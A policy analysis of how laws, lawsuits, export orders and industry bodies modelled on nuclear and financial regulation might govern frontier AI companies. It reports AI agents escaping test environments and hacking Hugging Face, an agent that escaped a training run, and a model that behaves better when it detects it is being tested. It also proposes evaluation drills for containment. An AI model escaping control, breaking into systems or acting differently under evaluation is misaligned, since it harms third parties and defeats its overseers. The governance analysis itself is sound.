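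The Joint Commitment originally had no timetable, but officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed one. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

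None of these dates had arrived by early December, so there was no compliance to assess yet. Setting dates is still an improvement, since the Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish a framework. But each company will write its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined any models.

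## What legal compulsion has done to AI companies so far

The September pledge leaves each company to write its own standards, as does much of the law that now binds these companies. But a company can break the law by ignoring its standards or lying about them. The main statutes are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

### Duties and fines

The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. That power is only four months old,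 a short time for an investigation, so it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. They must also publish a report before releasing each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that they may not lie about those risks or about whether they are following their framework. The state Attorney General enforces the law.

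New York's legislature first passed a harsher bill. CCIA, a technology industry lobby, objected that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating an amendment that, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, so no company has had to comply yet. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026.

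| Law | Central duty | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | California Attorney General |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | New York Attorney General |

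The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. The smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and at that rate it earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The largest European fine for OpenAI would be $600 million, or eleven days' revenue. If releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million to a company, a $1 million fine won't stop it, even if the company is certain to be caught. A $600 million fine could, if the company thought it had at least a one in six chance of paying it.

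### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice used SB 53 to check OpenAI's conduct against the company's own documents. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In September the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty, but both gave the Attorney General something to investigate.

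The law did much worse with the break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious incident OpenAI has found. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the company for two and a half days, but nobody was hurt. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

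The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which sounds closer to what happened. But under the statute, the deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Lawmakers chose these limits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and later signed SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now calls the veto a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, but it also had a commercial reason, because a stricter law would make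 its rivals pay for precautions that it now had to take anyway.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The federal government acted far more forcefully, using a law that Congress did not write for AI safety. Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government received a report about it.

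At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. It cited laws on exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

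The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often done this for computer chips bound for China, but never on this scale for an AI model. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

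Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the grounds for the order but not the duty to obey. The largest criminal fine for a single breach of the export-control act equals SB 53's top fine, but a wilful breach can also bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic could also act quickly because customers used Fable through servers that it or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, no order could have recalled the copies.

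The government lifted the order in stages, letting some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and removing the controls on both models on 30 June. In between, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks this method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that harmless coding requests are also blocked more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced future models, staff to help test them, and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

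The suspension itself probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it. The promise of early access may matter more than the classifier, because government testers could find a serious weakness before the public gets the model.

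OpenAI was affected even though it received no order. While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that made federal vetting of new models voluntary, but after 12 June a company could reasonably doubt that it was safe to refuse a request.

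### Lawsuits over the break-in

Liability relies on victims to sue, but Hugging Face, the obvious victim, indicated that it would not take legal action. In September it agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips. A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead. On 29 September, it asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

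LASST must first show that it has the right to sue, since it does not claim that it was hacked. It argues that it had to divert staff from other work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. Intent is a harder question, because the state's anti-hacking law covers people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI's staff did not know what the agents were doing. LASST replies that a developer cannot escape responsibility "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If the court rejects that argument, developers would have an incentive to supervise their agents less closely. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

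California's own suit is a more serious threat. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The first page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

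The state also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, they would owe $400,000, a trivial sum. But a court could instead count each misleading communication to the public about OpenAI's safeguards, which could make the total far larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

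Families have also sued over deaths. In August 2025 the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by its response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). At least eight states have since sued OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on children and vulnerable adults. British Columbia is suing over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

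These cases have probably done more than any statute to change how chatbots treat teenagers. But they concern harms with a known victim and a written record of the conversation, and it is much easier to sue over such harms than over a small increase in the chance of a disaster.

### How a public promise becomes enforceable

Consumer-deception law lets a government enforce promises that a company made voluntarily. If a company tells the public that it takes a certain precaution and it doesn't, the state can sue, provided the statement is specific enough to be false and likely to mislead people. Under California's unfair-competition law, the Attorney General does not have to show that any particular customer believed the statement or lost money. The complaint against OpenAI makes this kind of claim, alleging that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight and secure testing while failing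 to comply with its own policies.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook is an important precedent. The commission accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. In 2012 Facebook settled, without a fine, by accepting an order not to mislead users again. In 2019 the commission found that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. That was about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, three times the share that the AI Act allows.

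The same law could apply to the Joint Commitment. If a signatory falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, Trump's description of the agreement as only "morally binding" would be no defence. The law would be much less useful against a promise that a company "will aim to" do something. A company can also abandon a promise openly. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause training and published the new policy. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

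Deception law therefore punishes companies more readily for misleading the public than for endangering it. A developer that openly announced it would run a one in ten risk of catastrophe would mislead nobody. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. California is trying to fill this gap with its nuisance claim, asking the court to treat unsafe testing as a harm to the public, whatever OpenAI said about it. This is probably the weaker claim, because courts have less experience applying nuisance law to software than deception law to advertising.

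OpenAI is also bound by a more direct promise. When it restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with Bonta that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta could demand this because OpenAI needed the state's consent to restructure. Stock market listings may provide another check, because investors can sue a listed company that exaggerates its safety. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering shortly before the Fable order.

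### What companies did differently

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The law almost certainly prompted the timing, but Anthropic had been publishing safety policies since 2023, so the law changed the form of its promises more than their substance. The law will probably have more effect on companies that would otherwise have published nothing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring such frameworks, despite opposition from the federal government.

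Investigators have produced better evidence that compulsion works. OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the break-in at Hugging Face, which no law required it to do. But by the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The public learned of more than 50 others because OpenAI had admitted them to the Attorney General's office. Many may have been minor, and California complains that OpenAI still refuses to describe them properly, but a state with subpoenas learned of far more incidents than the company had volunteered.

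Legal pressure did not make OpenAI's containment reliable. Bonta's office announced its investigation in early September. On 20 September another agent escaped from a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. OpenAI already had a strong incentive to prevent a second incident. A company may spend more on safety because of a penalty and still lack the techniques it needs.

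### The case against compulsion

Companies hold much of the expertise that a regulator needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, accepts this and defends the law as a compromise in which developers design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. Checking also takes expertise, and few people have it. According to the report, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. Each move may be proper, but a state that recruits from such a small group will find it hard to stay independent of the industry.

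California also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies based there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that he isn't shielding AI companies for the money they bring the state.

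Rules can also become outdated quickly. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency because detailed technical rules cannot keep up with AI. Both the AI Act and SB 53, for instance, use the amount of training computation to decide whether their stricter duties apply, but developers keep finding ways to build better models with less of it. The Hugging Face gap is a weaker example, because SB 53 missed the incident by being too narrow from the day Newsom signed it. People had warned about models escaping human control long before then, and the legislature could have required companies to report escapes that hurt nobody.

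The strongest objection is that a government may use its power for something other than safety. When Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could have just ended the contract, as any dissatisfied customer might, but in February 2026 it also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation required defence contractors to certify that they would not use Anthropic's models, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5*. Anthropic sued, and the case was still under way in June.

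The Pentagon's supporters reasonably argue that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. That argument justifies buying from someone else, but it is much harder to see how it justifies pressing other firms to shun Anthropic, especially since the government did not need to show that the model was unsafe. A company watching this dispute would learn that keeping its own safety limits could cost it much more than SB 53's maximum fine for breaking them.

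The dispute also damaged trust in later safety orders. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable four months later without giving its reasons, some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic again. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials had wider concerns, but because the letter was private, outsiders had no way to tell. In its statement on the order, Anthropic still wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

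## Which nuclear lessons transfer to hazardous AI

The transparent statutory process that Anthropic asked for does not exist yet, and most proposals for one copy an institution from another industry, usually nuclear power or finance. Advocates can abuse such analogies by picking the resemblances that suit them and ignoring the differences. Supporters of self-regulation can cite INPO, while supporters of coercion can cite the closure of Peach Bottom, in the same industry and the same decade. An analogy with American nuclear power also rests on a single case, and nobody knows how that industry would have fared under other rules.

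### What the comparison can do

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction to rival states that could each sabotage the other's AI projects. The comparison can also make bold ideas respectable. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, so a similar plan for AI would have a precedent.

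Failed attempts to control nuclear technology can serve as warnings for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and Soviet spies stole secrets from the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI laboratory should not put off safety work in the belief that secrecy will give it a long lead.

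Hatz thinks these uses require only a little common ground between the technologies, but the warnings seem to require more. The Baruch Plan's failure is a lesson for AI only if today's rivals would react as the Soviet Union did, and nuclear spying is a lesson only if AI secrets leak as easily. The review also left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or recommend anything for AI. Writers who saw nothing to learn from reactors had little reason to write a work that would qualify, so the optimism Hatz finds in works on domestic safety rules is weak evidence that the rules would transfer.

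### Nine conditions

A fairer test is to list the conditions that helped peer review, insurance and regulation work in American nuclear power, and check whether they hold for frontier AI. The answer often differs for foreign models and open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and alter.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Leading US AI developers, late 2026 | With open-weight and foreign models |
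|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | Yes | More developers, far more users in control |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Partial | Unclear |
| Measurable performance | Fairly good | Poor | Worse, since users can alter a tested model |
| Agreed safety standards | Yes | Only beginning | No common standard |
| Local customers, not direct rivals | Yes, at first | No | Rivalry is fiercer |
| Believable regulatory threat | Yes | Real but erratic | Weak |
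| Insurable losses | In part | Small losses only | Often nobody to bill |
| Facilities that are hard to hide | Yes | Data centres yes, weights no | Nobody can recall copies |
| Slow technical change | Yes | No | No |

Frontier AI has few enough firms for peer regulation. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects an American oversight body to have perhaps a dozen members, about half the number of companies that ran American reactors in 2012. But a dozen American members would not include Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. Its Kimi K3 model rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Open weights are a separate problem because anyone with enough computing power can run a downloaded model, while only a few companies can run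 a reactor.

Companies in a hazardous industry partly share a reputation. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In that article, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI firms are now hostages of one another too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urges every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But AI companies also gain from looking safer than their rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wants those companies to copy the practice, and they may, but a company that wins staff and customers from a careless rival has less reason to help it improve. An accident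 with a Chinese model might damage American firms' reputations or bring them customers.

Measurement is a more serious gap. INPO can count a reactor's automatic shutdowns, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the maximum score on a benchmark, and a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this 2025 model openly showed such awareness about 13 per cent of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier models. The operators at Peach Bottom also knew when to stay awake, but an inspector's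 presence did not make the reactor itself run better. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards after testing.

Safety standards for AI are only beginning to take shape. The utilities that founded INPO could build on the NRC's rules, while the signatories of the September pledge are each writing their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all want rules only for the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But the companies disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that cannot block a release, while Anthropic has proposed a regime in which the government can block one. Some foreign developers reject the whole approach. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu,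 thinks security comes from broad access to models rather than from barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The old utilities had separate territories, but AI companies sell similar products to the same customers. Thomas reports that OpenAI cut its testing time before releases in response to competition. Rivalry also makes it hard to staff a peer review. INPO borrows staff from its members, but Victor, in the Los Angeles Times, expects few AI firms to part with key employees or risk losing their intellectual property. Foreign competition adds to the pressure. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, AI shares fell, and David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over approval of models.

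Victor thinks the American government may have lost the ability to make a credible threat. That is hard to accept in full, because when the government ordered Fable 5 offline, Anthropic complied the same evening. But a threat encourages self-regulation only if firms believe that good behaviour will keep the state away, and nobody knew what Anthropic could have done to avoid the order. The government is also short of stable expertise. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the head of the federal centre for AI standards resigned in July after about three months. The United States can threaten to close its market to foreign developers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

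Insurers could cover only a small part of the possible losses. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of September 2026 a swarm of misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The American nuclear pool would cover about 8 per cent of a $200 billion loss. Thomas points out that private insurers offer less cover for a nuclear plant than for an airliner. Insurance against hacking is a more encouraging but modest precedent. After decades of failure, insurers reduced losses mainly by making clients take old precautions, such as updating software promptly. With an open-weight model, whoever does the damage may be anonymous or unable to pay, and the developer may have earned nothing from the copy.

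Large AI projects are fairly hard to hide, for now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars soon. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose tracking advanced chips as inspectors track uranium, and one concludes that this could make AI treaties about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. But chips give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a trained model's weights without building anything. Finding a data centre also doesn't show inspectors whether the model being trained there is safe.

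AI changes much faster than reactors. INPO reviews a plant about every two years, whereas Moonshot announced Kimi K3 less than six weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since the summer because AI is helping to build its successors. One response is to slow the change by law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

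The lack of measures and standards should not discourage AI companies from trying peer review. The utilities had neither INPO's grades nor its performance index in 1979, and developed them after agreeing to inspect one another. AI companies could do the same. Rivalry, speed and foreign competition are harder to address, because no reviewing body can give AI companies separate territories or bind a developer that refuses to join.

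### An INPO for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that industry bodies can use leading firms' expertise and money to address new risks, and they make recommendations for such bodies and for national regulators. Victor makes a more specific case for an AI version of INPO. "Regulation" can mean learning about new risks or punishing firms that break rules, and Victor credits INPO with sticking to learning. The AI version would begin with the big firms working in the United States. It would hire engineers who worry about AI and pay them well, so that it need not rely on staff borrowed from members.

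Bhardwaj proposes that companies test one another's frontier models before release, agree on forbidden capabilities and submit to outside auditors, with the state as a "background enforcer". Both versions depend on a shared reputation strong enough to make rivals accept scrutiny. Victor doubts that any escape by an AI system so far has been serious enough to create that pressure, as the Three Mile Island accident did in the nuclear industry.

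Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the main case against this approach in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which focuses on ensuring that AI companies decide in the public's interest. An AI-generated digest of opposing views, printed under Victor's column in the Los Angeles Times, attributes a fuller version of the objection to a Brookings analysis. On this view, voluntary commitments are inadequate unless policymakers settle who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who punishes violations. Engineers also have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept, because that is a question of public values.

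This objection is hard to answer where companies decide whether to release a dangerous model, because honest firms that trust one another can still agree to neglect their neighbours. It is much weaker against using peer review to find faults, since a rival's engineer may spot a leaky test environment that a civil servant would miss. Victor and Bhardwaj don't really disagree with Wheeler about the need for government, and some of the companies don't either. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

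### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposes that each frontier company give a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. These embedded evaluators would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks, but the NRC's resident inspectors are just as close a precedent. Continuous access also helps with two of the missing conditions, because evaluators can keep up with fast technical change and have more evidence than a test the model might recognise.

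Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October 2026, starting with six people from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has also promised to give evaluators access.

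Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must have: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. The arrangement with METR does fairly well on all but independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its government examiner. Reuters also found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Thezvi, who welcomed the promise, thinks the companies have fallen short of the full access it implied, because they have intellectual property to protect. Still, the deal gives METR much more freedom than Gujarat's auditors had. A law that required such access and stopped companies from choosing their evaluators would remove the main objection.

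### A FINRA for AI, and the limits of antitrust law

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. OpenAI has confirmed plans for a similar body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

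The plan depends on agreed standards, measurable performance and, above all, a government that will make the tests compulsory. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that there should be a clear path from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. FINRA's record is also a warning. Its former head of enforcement thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would fund the writing of standards entirely from outside the industry, and let companies pay only for shared testing tools.

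Sacks thinks Amodei's call for legislation is regulatory capture, because large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of compliance but small developers cannot. The worry is reasonable in general, but it applies less to Hassabis's plan, which exempts start-ups and academic systems. Sacks himself thought that plan had merit. Thomas adds that a company already spending billions on computing power will hardly notice the cost of compliance.

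Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle for any scheme that rivals run themselves. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between companies to delay releasing their products looks a lot like an agreement to produce less and charge more. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to unsafe work, rejecting the argument that competition itself was the danger.

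Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies even from joint testing and sharing safety information. Those activities are much easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Amodei accepts that some coordination will need government support. A legal barrier would be unfortunate because, in Gan's model of three laboratories, a common pace did far more good than additional safety work. INPO faced less of this problem because it could press one utility to shut one reactor without asking all of them to sell less electricity.

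Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. In the first three, they stop voluntarily or by agreement. In the fourth, the law requires them to stop, so there is no private agreement for a court to strike down. Thomas proposes a statute that would make membership of a FINRA-style body compulsory, with a new federal agency to approve its rules, so that rivals could coordinate as stockbrokers do. *Governing AI Without Agencies* also treats antitrust as the central limit on private governance, but expects the United States to rely on industry bodies anyway, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. If that is right, US developers may end up regulating themselves through bodies where they can share information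 but cannot lawfully agree on the pace of development.

### Pooled liability

Hatz cites Trout (2024) for the proposal to copy nuclear liability law for AI. Nuclear regimes typically hold the operator liable regardless of fault, cap its liability, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Reddy stresses retrospective premiums, charged after an accident, which give reactor owners a stake in one another's safety and would do the same for AI companies.

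As in nuclear power, the premiums would do little to make a company more careful. The scheme also works only if the pool can cover the losses. Six companies promising $10 billion each could pay for many accidents, but not for the botnet that Amodei fears. A liability cap would be harder to justify for AI companies because, unlike the early reactor builders, they have not waited for one before building. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability and thinks obeying safety rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Compulsory insurance for ordinary losses would still be useful, particularly if premiums rose for companies whose agents keep escaping.

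Deciding who the operator is would also be hard. The developer is an obvious choice when it runs the model on its own servers, but for a downloaded model, the law would have to choose between a developer that no longer controls it and a user who may be impossible to find.

### An international agency

Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies as safe. Those that refused could lose access to frontier models and markets. He bases the idea on the IAEA, whose inspectors account for uranium. An AI agency would probably have to account for chips in the same way, and it would depend mostly on facilities that are hard to hide and governments willing to punish violators.

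The history of the Baruch Plan suggests how China might respond to an American-led body. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi Jinping called even Amodei's proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to keep the bomb from others. The United States and China have not reached that point with AI. Kahn adds that a country could develop a dangerous model only for its armed forces, and that losing access to the American market would not threaten such a project.

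Smaller agreements are more promising. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Chernobyl, governments agreed to report accidents long before they agreed on how to prevent them.

### Grading an AI company

Most of these difficulties appear together when one imagines an actual evaluation. Suppose an industry body that copies INPO's methods sends a team to a company that runs thousands of agents on its own research. INPO's evaluators watch people work and do not just read their procedures, so this team might:

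- release a harmless test agent and see whether it can get out of the test environment
- set off an alarm at three in the morning and time how long the staff take to stop the run
- repeat a sample of the company's safety tests, with some of them disguised as ordinary work
- try to copy the model's weights
- interview staff in private about the last time somebody wanted to delay a model

The alarm drill would be particularly informative because testing the model alone would not reveal a slow human response like the one California alleges in OpenAI's September escape.

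Most of the team would need to be permanent staff of the industry body, including people who can tell when a model is only pretending to be well behaved. Engineers from rival companies could help with the alarm drill, where they would see little of commercial value. They should probably not see training methods or release plans, to protect trade secrets and because sharing such plans among competitors could lead to an antitrust case. Government specialists with security clearance could run the tests for biological weapons. But some secrets are directly relevant to safety, so the permanent staff would need more access than METR has now.

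Suppose the staff take 90 minutes to stop the run, and the team gives the company a 4 on INPO's scale of 1 to 5. INPO would tell the chief executive, share the grade with the other chief executives and expect the insurer to take notice. In AI, those other chief executives would be competing for the same customers and might leak the grade. No insurer has the power over AI companies that the utilities' mutual insurer has over its members. If the rivals jointly refused to do business with the company, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

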